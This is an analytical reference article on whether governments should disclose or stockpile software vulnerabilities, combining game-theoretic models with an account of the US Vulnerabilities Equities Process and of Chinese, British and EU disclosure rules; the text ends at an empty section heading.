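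2. The finder discloses or stockpiles. If it discloses, the software's maker repairs the flaw at once and the game ends.
3. If it stockpiles, the other state may find the flaw as well. B does so with probability 1 − *p*, and A with probability *p*.
4. A state that finds the flaw second has the same choice, and disclosure again ends the game.

Neither state can tell whether it has found the flaw first or second, so it has to make the same choice in both cases.

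Moore and colleagues set the value of holding a flaw that the rival lacks at 1, and the harm when only the rival holds one at −1. If both states hold the flaw, the two values cancel out and only the public harm remains.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Either state discloses | 0 for both |
| Only one state has the flaw, and stockpiles it | 1 − δ for that state, −1 − δ for the other |
| Both find the flaw and stockpile it | −δ for both |

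A's expected payoffs follow from the probabilities. For example, if B always discloses, A gains by stockpiling only if A finds the flaw first (probability *p*) and B then fails to find it (also *p*), so A expects *p*²(1 − δ). The full list is:

- Both stockpile: *p*²(1 − δ) − (1 − *p*)²(1 + δ) − 2*p*(1 − *p*)δ, which simplifies to 2*p* − 1 − δ
- A stockpiles and B discloses: *p*²(1 − δ)
- A discloses and B stockpiles: −(1 − *p*)²(1 + δ)
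- Both disclose: 0

B's payoffs are the same with *p* and 1 − *p* exchanged.

### From prisoner's dilemma to chicken

When the states are equally skilled, the harm to the public determines what kind of game they are in.

| A state's choice, with *p* = 0.5 | Payoff if δ = 0.2 | Payoff if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, and the rival stockpiles too | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Disclose against a rival that stockpiles | −0.3 | −0.375 |
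| Stockpile against a rival that discloses | +0.2 | +0.125 |
| Disclose, and the rival discloses too | 0 | 0 |

With δ = 0.2, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If B discloses, A gets 0.2 by stockpiling and 0 by disclosing. If B stockpiles, A loses 0.2 by stockpiling and 0.3 by disclosing, because A gives up its own weapons and still faces the flaws that only B has found. Stockpiling is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stockpile and each loses 0.2, although each would get 0 if both disclosed. Neither can do better by changing its choice alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

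With δ = 0.5, the game becomes chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) describes chicken as a simple model of nuclear deterrence and brinkmanship. A still prefers to stockpile if B discloses, but if B stockpiles, A now loses less by disclosing. In each of the two stable outcomes, one state stockpiles and the other discloses. Each state would rather be the one that stockpiles, but the game does not determine which one will.

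The change comes at δ = 1/3. Against a rival that stockpiles, stockpiling is at least as good as disclosing when

−δ ≥ −(1 + δ)/4

which means 4δ ≤ 1 + δ, or δ ≤ 1/3.

The same result can be reached without algebra. Suppose A has found the flaw, and B stockpiles everything it finds. There are three equally likely possibilities: only A has found it, A found it first and B second, or B found it first and A second. A is the only holder in the first case, so stockpiling gives A a one-third chance of an advantage worth 1, but it reduces A's payoff by δ in every case. Disclosing gives 0, so A should stockpile only if δ is no more than 1/3.

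Mutual disclosure isn't stable at any δ below 1. If B always discloses, A can gain *p*²(1 − δ) by stockpiling, which is positive whenever A has any chance of finding the flaw. Stockpiling also exposes A to no risk from B. If B had already found the flaw, the maker would have repaired it, so A can infer that it was first. At worst, B finds the flaw later and has it repaired.

This result depends on Moore and colleagues' decision to limit δ to 1. If the public harm were greater than the value of the advantage, each state would disclose regardless of what the other did. Schneier's view that the military should obviously alert the manufacturer amounts to a claim that δ is above 1 for common software. The game can't show whether he is right, because δ is an input.

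Fear of the rival's stockpile isn't enough to produce the result either. If A gained nothing from being the only one to hold a flaw, it would disclose every flaw it found, since a patch stops both B and criminals from using it. So a state that wants only safety will stockpile only if it has some reason to value access to its rival's networks, such as watching the rival's hackers or preparing for a possible war. The game assumes that such a reason exists, which is part of Buchanan's argument.

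### When one state is more skilled

If the states differ in skill, A stockpiles against a stockpiling rival if δ is at most *p*/(2 − *p*), and B does so if δ is at most (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 0.7, these limits are about 0.54 for A and 0.18 for B, so if δ is 0.2, A stockpiles and B discloses. B, the weaker state, switches to disclosure at a lower δ because when it finds a flaw, its rival probably either has it already or will find it later.

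Moore and colleagues conclude that disclosure is least likely between equals, and suggest that one state's superiority might bring a "cyber Pax Romana". In *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, a policy version of the paper, Friedman, Moore and Procaccia therefore advise the United States to keep its technical lead.

That peace would leave most flaws open. With *p* = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, B discloses everything it finds, but it finds only 19 percent of the flaws, whether before or after A. A keeps the other 81 percent. The researchers acknowledge that a state's willingness to disclose matters little if it seldom has anything to disclose.

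They also point out that by tolerating cybercriminals, Russia may raise δ for everyone and so cause more flaws to be repaired. This happens only if the officials who decide count the harm to the public. If they ignore it, δ is effectively 0 and both states always stockpile.

### When the states can attack

In the first game, a stockpiled flaw is a threat that neither state carries out. Moore and colleagues' second game, "cyber hawk", lets the states use the flaw to attack. The first state to do so gains 1 and its victim loses 1, with no separate public harm. If both states have the flaw, A strikes first with probability *q*, which measures how ready A is to attack compared with B.

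Two equally skilled states both plan to attack as long as *q* is between 0.25 and 0.75. A state that is quicker to attack than its rival stockpiles the flaws it finds, however unskilled it is. A state that would never strike first discloses the flaws it finds unless it is at least twice as skilled as its rival. Mutual disclosure is again unstable, because a state that attacks a discloser can expect to gain *p*².

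Moore and colleagues apply this to a treaty banning offensive cyber operations, which Russia had proposed and the United States had resisted. If the United States complied and Russia secretly didn't, *q* would be small for the United States, which might then disclose the flaws it had found while Russia used its own to attack. This is a reasonable worry about a ban that nobody can verify. But the game leaves out retaliation and escalation, so it probably makes attack look more attractive than it is.

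Schramm, Alderson and colleagues (2012), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace*, studied when to use a flaw, not whether to disclose it. In their model, a weapon usually becomes more effective as its owner develops it, but the rival may find the same flaw first and make the weapon useless. They found that a forced delay puts a state at a severe disadvantage. In one example, no level of skill at finding flaws could make up for having to wait more than nine periods before acting. Axelrod and Iliev found more reason to wait, because the stakes in their model vary.

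Schramm and colleagues also assume that a state that finds a flaw knows at once whether its rival has it. Under that assumption, a state in the first game would disclose any flaw its rival also had, because 0 is better than −δ. Only flaws known to one state would stay open, and the expected loss to each of two equally skilled states would fall from δ to δ/2. Secrecy is therefore part of why shared flaws go unrepaired. But if the states could also attack, one that learned its rival had the same flaw might use it before losing it.

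### A separate chance of rediscovery

In the first game, *p* determines both who finds the flaw first and whether the other state finds it later. Equally skilled states therefore rediscover half of each other's flaws, far more than the 2017 studies measured. Moore and colleagues were aware of this problem and also plotted results using a separate rediscovery probability, *r*.

For equally skilled states, the plot can be replaced by a simple formula, which is this reference's own extension of the game. If both stockpile, each still expects −δ. If A discloses and B stockpiles, A suffers only when B finds the flaw first (probability 1/2) and A doesn't rediscover it (probability 1 − *r*). A's expected payoff is then −(1 − *r*)(1 + δ)/2. Mutual stockpiling is stable when −δ is at least this large, which simplifies to:

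δ ≤ (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

Setting *r* to 0.5 gives 1/3, as before. The right-hand side is again the chance that a state with the flaw is the only one that has it.

| Chance of rediscovery, *r* | Highest δ at which mutual stockpiling is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |

Moore and colleagues thought 0.1 was about right for Windows. They cite a study of Microsoft's records from 2002 to 2004, in which about 8 percent of flaws had been reported again before they became public. At that rate, two states would both keep a flaw even if the harm to their own publics were four-fifths of its value as a weapon.

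More frequent rediscovery makes mutual stockpiling less stable, but mutual disclosure is stable only if rediscovery is certain. Against a rival that always discloses, a state can still gain (1 − *r*)(1 − δ)/2 by stockpiling. With δ = 0.2, this gain falls from 0.36 at *r* = 0.1 to 0.04 at *r* = 0.9. At high rates of rediscovery, the states are usually in a game of chicken, but a state gains little by being the only one to stockpile.

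A state can also try to raise its own rate of rediscovery. Friedman and colleagues suggest monitoring networks for signs that an adversary is testing its exploits. When they doubled the American rediscovery rate in their model, the adversary disclosed under a wider range of conditions.

One of Moore and colleagues' 2010 predictions about rediscovery has held up poorly. They expected states to be less aggressive toward the systems that control power grids and refineries, because these were widely known to be insecure and rivals would probably find the same weaknesses. They also pointed out that few attacks on such systems had come to light. Stuxnet was discovered the same year, and the Ukrainian blackouts and Volt Typhoon followed. The prediction may have failed partly because the game treats patching as instant. A power plant can take many months to install a patch, so disclosing a flaw there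 protects the owner much less than the game assumes.

### Hunting as a contest for share

A government can improve its chances of finding flaws by hiring more people or buying more computing power. The second extension, also this reference's own, lets the government choose how much to hunt.

If both states stockpile, A's payoff is 2*p* − 1 − δ. A can't reduce δ by hunting more, but it can increase *p*, its share of the first discoveries. Every gain for A is an equal loss for B. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the amounts of hunting by A and B, let *p* = *h*₁/(*h*₁ + *h*₂), and let each unit of hunting cost *k*. A's payoff is then:

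2*h*₁/(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − 1 − δ − *kh*₁

One more unit of hunting brings A a benefit of 2*h*₂/(*h*₁ + *h*₂)² and costs *k*. A should hunt until the two are equal, and so should B. This happens for both states only when each hunts 1/(2*k*). If the cost of hunting halves, each state hunts twice as much but still finds half the flaws first and spends the same as before.

Suppose that being the only holder of a flaw is worth $1 million and that hunting costs $1,000 an hour. Each state hunts for 500 hours and spends $500,000. Then a new tool cuts the cost to $500 an hour. The table shows the possible results for each state, excluding harm to the public.

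| Response to the cheaper tool | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 500 hours | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| A increases to 914 hours, its best response, and B stays at 500 | −$164,000 | −$543,000 |
| Both increase to 1,000 hours | −$500,000 | −$500,000 |

The states could save half their money by each hunting for 500 hours instead of 1,000. But if B stays at 500 hours, A can raise its share to about 65 percent by hunting more, and B can do the same to A. Both therefore hunt more, and the saving disappears. The hunting is pre-emptive, because A hunts for 1,000 hours in the expectation that B will too. If B didn't hunt at all, A could find every flaw first with a token effort.

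The calculation assumes that both states keep stockpiling. A could instead hunt somewhat less and disclose what it finds. That becomes the better plan once δ passes about 0.30, slightly below the earlier limit of 1/3.

Economists call this way of dividing a prize a Tullock contest. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) uses a more elaborate version in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. Spending on defense in that model can give the attacker a reason to spend more, because there is more defense to wear down. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that giving an attacker and a defender the same AI model doesn't help the defender and may make things worse. The defender gains only by having the better model for a while. In both papers one side attacks and the other defends, whereas A and B each do both, so the papers support the general pattern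 but not the exact numbers here.

The game always has exactly one flaw to find, however hard the states look. If two real states doubled their hunting, they would find more flaws, and probably more of the same ones. This would raise *r* and make stockpiling less attractive. Cheaper hunting could therefore lead states to search more but give them less reason to stockpile the flaws they find.

### Slow patches and different software

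Moore and colleagues call instant patching an unrealistic simplification. People install patches slowly, so the public stays exposed for a while after disclosure, which makes disclosure worth less than 0. But the discloser's own exploit also keeps working on unpatched machines abroad, so disclosure doesn't give up the whole advantage.

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) allows for both effects. In its model, states act over many rounds and install patches gradually. They can build exploits from each other's patches, and can capture an exploit and reuse it against the attacker.

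Bao and colleagues found a case in which both states disclose and neither attacks, which is impossible in either of the 2010 games. In this case, one state finds flaws far more easily than its rival but has much more to lose from an attack. If that state attacked, the rival would very probably capture the exploit and use it in return. If it stockpiled, the rival might find the flaw and attack. So it discloses the flaw and finishes patching before the rival can build an exploit from the patch.

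This peace is fragile. When Bao and colleagues removed the ability to capture exploits, both states attacked until the end of the game. When the researchers slowed the rival's patching, the first state attacked the rival's unpatched machines. The case shows that both states can choose to disclose even when the model leaves out public harm, but only when attacks are easy to copy and patching is fast.

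In another case, the best strategy is to disclose a flaw, wait two rounds while patching, and then attack a rival that patches more slowly. This contradicts Moore and colleagues' assumption that a state must use a flaw either for defense or for offense. Friedman and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that companies release their patches to everyone, and that a rival who noticed a secret repair could work out the flaw from it. Both sides do usually get the patch, but one may install it faster than the other.

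The assumption that both states use the same software was more realistic in 2010, when around 90 percent of internet users ran Windows, according to Friedman and colleagues. If only A still uses a program, δ is 0 for B and A can't use an exploit for that program against B, so B should stockpile the vulnerability and A should disclose it.

Friedman and colleagues also made the harms unequal. They doubled what the United States loses when its adversary has the advantage, and the United States became more likely to disclose. The larger loss can affect that decision only if it also counts when both states have the flaw, because a state that never finds a flaw has no decision to make about it.

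### More players and unequal flaws

Moore and colleagues warn that a third state might change the outcome. As more states hunt for flaws, a state that finds one is less likely to be the only one that has it, which favors disclosure. But a single disclosure protects everyone, so each state may wait for another to give up its exploit first.

The 2010 game also gives all flaws equal value as weapons. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that malicious developers concentrate on only about 5 percent of known vulnerabilities. Many of the others would give a state little or no advantage, so a state that discloses most of the flaws it finds may still be keeping nearly all the useful ones.

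Officials may also misjudge which flaws are dangerous. Expert advice on which patches to prioritize initially left out the Windows flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya later exploited. Suciu and colleagues' system predicts much more accurately than earlier methods whether someone will develop a working exploit. But it learns from technical articles and sample code that appear after disclosure, which an agency doesn't have when it has just found a secret flaw.

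### Playing more than once

Rival states choose between stockpiling and disclosing again and again, but Friedman and colleagues describe the game in their model as "not iterative or cumulative". A state that stockpiles in a game about a single flaw never faces its rival's reaction, whereas over many flaws each state could disclose as long as the other does, and go back to stockpiling if the other cheats.

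The prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.2 shows when this could work. A state that cheats gains 0.2 on the current flaw but loses 0.2 on every later flaw if the rival notices and stockpiles from then on. If *w* is the value of a payoff on the next flaw relative to the same payoff now, the future losses are worth 0.2*w*/(1 − *w*). The state gains nothing overall by cheating if *w* is at least 0.5. Governments that expect to remain rivals for decades should easily meet this condition.

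Cheating is hard to notice because a state can see what its rival discloses but not what it keeps. If each act of cheating has only a probability *m* of being detected, cooperation requires *w* to be at least 1/(1 + *m*). With *m* = 0.05, that is about 0.95, so cooperation is possible only between governments that care almost as much about the next flaw as about this one. Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as cheating, and neither is likely to promise to keep no flaws at all.

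Later researchers have added more flaws or more rounds without testing this kind of bargain. In *Disclose or Exploit?*, Chen, Han and colleagues model two states competing over a series of flaws, but neither state's choice about one flaw depends on what happened with earlier ones. A state can exploit a flaw for a time before disclosing it, and the first to disclose gets a reward. In simulations, a state that took three times as long as its rival to find flaws did best by disclosing at once. This agrees with the 2010 finding about weaker states, but the reason is different. Chen and colleagues' payoffs include no harm from being attacked, so a slow state discloses early mainly to get the reward before its rival does.

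Bao and colleagues study several rounds of play over a single flaw and find that states are more aggressive when the game is short, because they ignore later losses. This fits the idea that a longer relationship encourages restraint, but their game is zero-sum. Whatever one state gains the other loses, so the two have nothing to gain by cooperating.

In a repeated game, the value of another flaw also depends on how many the state already holds. A state with three reliable ways into its rival's ministries gains little from a fourth, but the fourth flaw endangers its own hospitals as much as if it were the first. So the state should disclose more of the flaws it finds as its stockpile grows. But if a planned operation needs several exploits at once, or if existing ones keep failing, the fourth may be worth as much as the first.

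## How governments decide whether a flaw gets fixed

In the formal model, each state acts as a single decision-maker. A real government contains people who want to use a flaw and people who want it fixed, sometimes in the same agency. The NSA, for example, breaks into foreign networks and also helps protect American military ones. Choosing whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret is called an equities decision, after Washington's term for the interests that different agencies have at stake.

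The United States, Britain, China and the European Union have published rules that affect whether a flaw gets fixed. The American and British rules cover flaws the government has found or acquired. The Chinese and European rules require companies to tell the authorities about flaws in their products, often before a patch exists.

### Heartbleed and the American process

The US government wrote the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010, though Threatpost traces earlier versions to 2008. The process stayed secret until April 2014, when the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied this and, to support its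 denial, revealed that the government had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing" such flaws. The cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day recounts this history in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

Later that month, in *Heartbleed*, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel (2014), listed nine questions he wanted answered whenever an agency proposed to keep a flaw secret. Four concern the danger at home: how widely the vulnerable product is used in important American systems, whether leaving the flaw unpatched creates significant risk, how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with it, and whether the government would notice if someone else exploited it. Three concern the flaw's usefulness: how badly the government needs the intelligence the flaw could provide, whether it could get that intelligence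 another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. He also asked how likely others were to find the flaw and whether anyone could fix it.

These questions cover most of the quantities in Moore and colleagues' model, including the harm to the public, the value of an advantage and the chance of rediscovery. But none covers how a rival government would react, or whether it might be frightened, if it learned that the United States had kept the flaw. Rivals appear in the list only as potential attackers.

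The process barely operated before 2014. Daniel later told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council, the president's forum for coordinating security policy. In his 2014 statement, he said only that officials had "re-invigorated" their efforts that spring. For more than three years, most of the agencies bound by the disclosure policy did not follow it, and outsiders had no way of finding out.

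### Who decides, and in what order

The government released the 2010 charter in 2016, in response to a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In November 2017 the White House published a revised charter. It gives priority to the public's interest and the security of important systems unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

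The Equities Review Board makes the decision. Its members come from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The Defense Department's representatives include the NSA and Cyber Command, and the NSA runs the board's secretariat. The National Security Council oversees the process.

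According to Zero Day, a flaw moves through the process as follows:

1. The agency that has the flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five days to say whether disclosing or keeping the flaw would affect their work.
4. If the agencies disagree, the one that found the flaw can bring in experts to argue its case. If they still can't agree, the board votes.
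5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses to keep the flaw, it reconsiders every year until it discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public or patched.

If the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting a flaw it has kept secret, the board has one business day to decide whether to disclose it. Instead of choosing full disclosure or secrecy, the board can also warn only selected organizations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or tell the maker by "indirect means", which the document does not explain.

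Some flaws never reach the board because agencies do not have to submit those they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or get from a foreign government under certain agreements. The agency only has to report the exclusion to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws it has excluded. Threatpost reported that after the 2017 revision, Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the charter still exempted flaws covered by partner agreements and "sensitive operations".

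The exception for purchases may cover some of the flaws that most need review. A seller who plans to sell the same flaw to other customers will want a non-disclosure agreement, so other buyers may already have the flaws that these agreements cover. That makes them poor flaws to keep secret, and the exploits that RAND's developers bought from outsiders were indeed short-lived. But if the government broke such agreements, sellers might sell only to other buyers.

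### What the disclosure figures leave out

For years the only official figures were percentages. In 2015 the NSA reported that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Officials later said that the VEP as a whole had disclosed more than 90 percent.

Such a percentage doesn't show how many flaws the government kept, or how long it used the others before disclosing them. EternalBlue could count as a disclosure, although the NSA used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. In 2016 Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, tried to estimate the totals from public statements and interviews. He concluded that the government probably kept fewer than ten new flaws a year and held dozens in total, far fewer than many experts had thought.

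Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, predicted "breathless claims" about massive stockpiles. In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, he promised annual reports that would disprove such claims. The public did not get a first count until early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden released a single page covering the 2023 fiscal year.

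According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had withheld in earlier years and then reconsidered. The number that makers later patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

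If the government disclosed ten reconsidered flaws every year and its stockpile did not shrink, it would have to keep at least ten new ones a year to replace them. Together with the 29 new flaws it disclosed, that would make at least 39 new submissions. The board would then have disclosed at most 74 percent of them at the first review, though nine-tenths might still be disclosed eventually. Alternatively, the stockpile may have shrunk in 2023, which could have happened if Healey's estimate of new additions was still accurate. One year's figures aren't enough to tell whether it shrank.

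The appendix also gives no reason for the ten disclosures. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and once advised the government's Cyber Safety Review Board, told Zero Day that reviewers must have decided each earlier time that the risk had not grown enough to stop using the flaws. Perhaps officials then found that someone else was exploiting them, which would be valuable evidence about rediscovery. Or perhaps the agencies had better exploits by then and lost very little by disclosing the flaws.

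Congress receives more information than the public. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the intelligence committees a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they excluded from it and how many the government disclosed. The public appendix has to include only the number disclosed and the number known to have been patched, so the public would not learn the retention rate even if the government complied in full. Reformers have proposed publishing total numbers, which would not reveal which flaws the government held or how it had found them.

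Wyden's office told Zero Day that even the classified reports do not give Congress enough information for proper oversight. An aide said the public doesn't know how often agencies that use flaws outvote agencies that defend against them. A board can follow its charter and still usually vote to keep flaws secret, so the public can learn little from the list of members without the voting record.

### A policy that a president can change

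Most of the VEP has no basis in law. In 2017 Andi Wilson of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group that had pressed for reform, welcomed the new charter but warned that any administration could alter it "with the stroke of a pen". FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) notes that senators from both parties had introduced a bill that May to write the process into law. Congress never passed the bill, though the charter adopted many of its provisions.

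Congress did later impose the reporting requirements. Under the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency must also tell the intelligence committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit. The provision does not mention changes to how the board decides which flaws to disclose. A president could apparently replace the preference for disclosure with one for secrecy without triggering this duty.

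In early 2025, Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the second Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, making retention the default. No published figures for 2025 or 2026 show whether it did.

The larger pressure for change has come from AI, which can find many more flaws than a board can review one at a time. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects findings from government and industry and coordinates repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). That September, Daniel and Healey argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming surge of AI-found flaws requires changes to how the United States decides which ones to keep secret. A process that discloses 39 flaws a year averages fewer than one disclosure a week. If submissions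 rose a hundredfold, ten departments could hardly spend five days on each one.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on September 1, 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in software or another network product it provides in China must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features and possible harm.

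Under the rule, researchers also generally may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has a patch, and they may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the maker. As a result, the ministry often learns about a flaw when almost nobody else knows about it.

The regulation's stated purpose is to prevent security risks, and it requires makers to fix flaws promptly and tell their customers how to install the fix. Reporting flaws to the government early can serve that purpose, because officials can then protect power plants and hospitals before a patch is ready. The ban on publishing unpatched flaws also resembles practice elsewhere, where researchers usually give makers time to finish a repair.

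*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team. The team's partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, as well as a military contractor and a university research center with links to military hacking.

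The Ministry of State Security also has its own vulnerability database. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that 151 Chinese security companies supplied it with at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. They derived these minimums from what the companies must submit to remain partners. The ministry appears to receive far more flaws from private companies than the VEP discloses, although many of those it receives may be of little use to an attacker.

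The evidence that reported flaws reach a Chinese intelligence agency is strong, but the evidence that the agency uses them is only suggestive. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* concluded that an increase in zero-day use by Chinese hackers "likely" reflected the first full year of the reporting rule. The timing fits, but Microsoft did not trace a particular flaw from a mandatory report to an attack. The hackers already had one of the flaws it cited, in file-transfer software made by SolarWinds, in July 2021, before the rule took effect. The increase could also have come from Chinese agencies finding or buying more flaws themselves.

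One early case shows that officials expect compliance. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that software worldwide uses to record its activity. He told the Apache Software Foundation, the American organization that maintains Log4j. The following month, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The penalty was mild, but it gave other Chinese companies a clear reason to report sooner.

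### Courier in both systems

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the flaw in Courier and the agency wants to keep it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies the next day. Within five more days, the Department of Homeland Security objects because hospitals run Courier. If the board immediately votes for disclosure, the NSA has another seven business days to tell Courier's maker, so the maker learns of the flaw within about three weeks. But if the board votes to keep it secret, the maker may hear nothing for years. If the NSA had bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, Homeland Security would have had no chance to object.

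Suppose instead that a researcher at a Chinese security company finds the flaw and tells Courier's maker, which sells the program in China. The maker needs 60 days to write and test a patch but must report the flaw to the Chinese ministry within two days. For the next 58 days, Chinese officials know about a flaw that Courier's users cannot patch. If an intelligence agency received the report at once and took 22 days to build an exploit, the median in RAND's data, it would have 36 days to use the exploit before the patch came out. An American researcher who reported the same flaw to the maker would have no general duty to tell the U.S. government.

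But the two systems interact. If the American board votes to disclose a flaw in Courier, the NSA tells Courier's maker. Because the maker sells Courier in China, it then has to report the flaw there too. A decision meant to protect American hospitals could reveal the flaw to Beijing about eight weeks before the patch. How fully foreign companies comply with the Chinese rule is not publicly known, but an American official could reasonably worry that disclosure would help Beijing.

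The Chinese rule also makes secrecy riskier, because if the board keeps the flaw secret and a Chinese company later finds it, Beijing is now more likely to learn about it quickly. The best response would be to disclose the flaw but shorten the time between notifying the maker and releasing the patch, for example by giving the maker a tested repair along with the description.

No published Chinese rule explains what happens when an intelligence agency finds a flaw itself. The 48-hour rule requires flaws to be reported to the Chinese government, while US officials use the VEP to decide whether to disclose flaws their government already knows about, so comparing the two does not show which government keeps more flaws secret.

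### Britain and the European Union

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its equities process in November 2018. Like the NSA, GCHQ both attacks and defends networks. It starts from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. Its experts then consider whether the flaw can be fixed, how much the country needs the intelligence, and how much danger the flaw poses to British users. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that handles disputed cases. GCHQ reviews retained flaws at least once a year, and an independent commissioner oversees the process.

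The British process involves fewer departments than the American one, but it gives the senior defender a stronger position. It also lets GCHQ skip the review for flaws that an allied government has already considered and shared, and for flaws in products that their makers no longer support. The second exception is sensible because disclosing a flaw helps little when nobody will write a patch. But it could leave many old machines exposed, since hospitals and factories often use equipment long after support ends.

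Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has instead required makers to report any flaw in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this and a fuller notice within 72, both to a national cybersecurity team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The national team normally passes the reports on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

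More than 50 security experts objected to this plan in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government bodies would have access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal and governments could misuse. They asked the EU to forbid governments from using the reports for intelligence or attack, and to require reports only after a fix was available. The final law lets national teams delay sharing a report for security reasons, and in exceptional cases a maker can limit what ENISA receives.

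The European reporting duty is narrower than the Chinese one because it applies only once someone is exploiting a flaw, so a government that received the report would not be the first to know. The early warning also needs little technical detail. But the fuller notice may describe a flaw that has no patch yet, and an intelligence agency that worked closely with its country's national cybersecurity team could learn something useful from it. Europeans who criticize the Chinese rule therefore have to rely on differences in who receives the reports and what the law allows the recipients to do, and a foreign government may not find those differences reassuring.

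### Reasons to keep some flaws

The best argument for keeping a flaw secret is that some intelligence is worth the risk. Daniel warned that by disclosing a flaw, the government could lose a chance to stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American designs. A secret flaw might even help the government find more dangerous flaws that hostile hackers were already using. Buchanan described intrusions for this last purpose as defensive.

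Joyce, who had led the NSA's hacking unit before moving to the White House, also regarded disclosing every flaw as unilateral disarmament, as did the NSA's Richard Ledgett, because criminals and hostile states would not end their own programs in return. He knew of no country that disclosed everything. He also thought U.S. disclosures were unlikely to fix the flaws its adversaries were using, since the United States can't see which ones they have found.

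The second argument depends on the rate of rediscovery. If rival agencies find the same flaws as rarely as the outsiders in RAND's data did, most American disclosures would repair flaws that no rival held, and the United States would give up its own access without reducing its rivals'. If the overlap is larger, more disclosures would take access away from both sides. The Buckeye case shows that overlap occurs, and China's reporting rule has probably increased it since Joyce wrote, because reports that once went only to a software maker now also go to the state.

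Neither argument shows that every flaw a government keeps secret is worth keeping secret. A rival's refusal to disclose flaws explains why an advantage would be valuable, but the government still has to weigh that advantage against the harm at home.

### Reasons to disclose by default

Joyce and Daniel both accepted that disclosure is usually right. Daniel, much like Schneier, reasoned that Americans depend on the same systems as everyone else. The dispute is mostly about who should have to prove their case. If disclosure is the default, an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to justify doing so, and the flaw gets fixed if the arguments are evenly balanced or a fact is missing.

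A board deciding whether to disclose a flaw often lacks some of the facts it needs. Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even a software maker struggles to judge how dangerous a flaw is. The maker may know its direct customers, but other companies build its code into medical devices, bank machines and industrial equipment without telling it. An estimate based on known customers will therefore usually be too low. If a board weighs an agency's detailed account of the intelligence it expects against an incomplete list of potential victims, it is likely to keep too many flaws secret.

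The theft of EternalBlue is another reason to disclose flaws by default, since an agency that keeps fewer exploits has fewer that can be stolen. The agency would also give up less than under total disclosure, because it could still keep the few flaws it had a convincing case for keeping.

Daniel's suggested compromise, using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it, works best when an agency has one target and can get what it needs in weeks. It works badly for pre-positioning, because access to a rival's power grid is useful only if it lasts until a war. A strict time limit would therefore restrict preparation for attack more than ordinary espionage, which would help ease the dilemma but make military planning harder.

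### What a rival can observe

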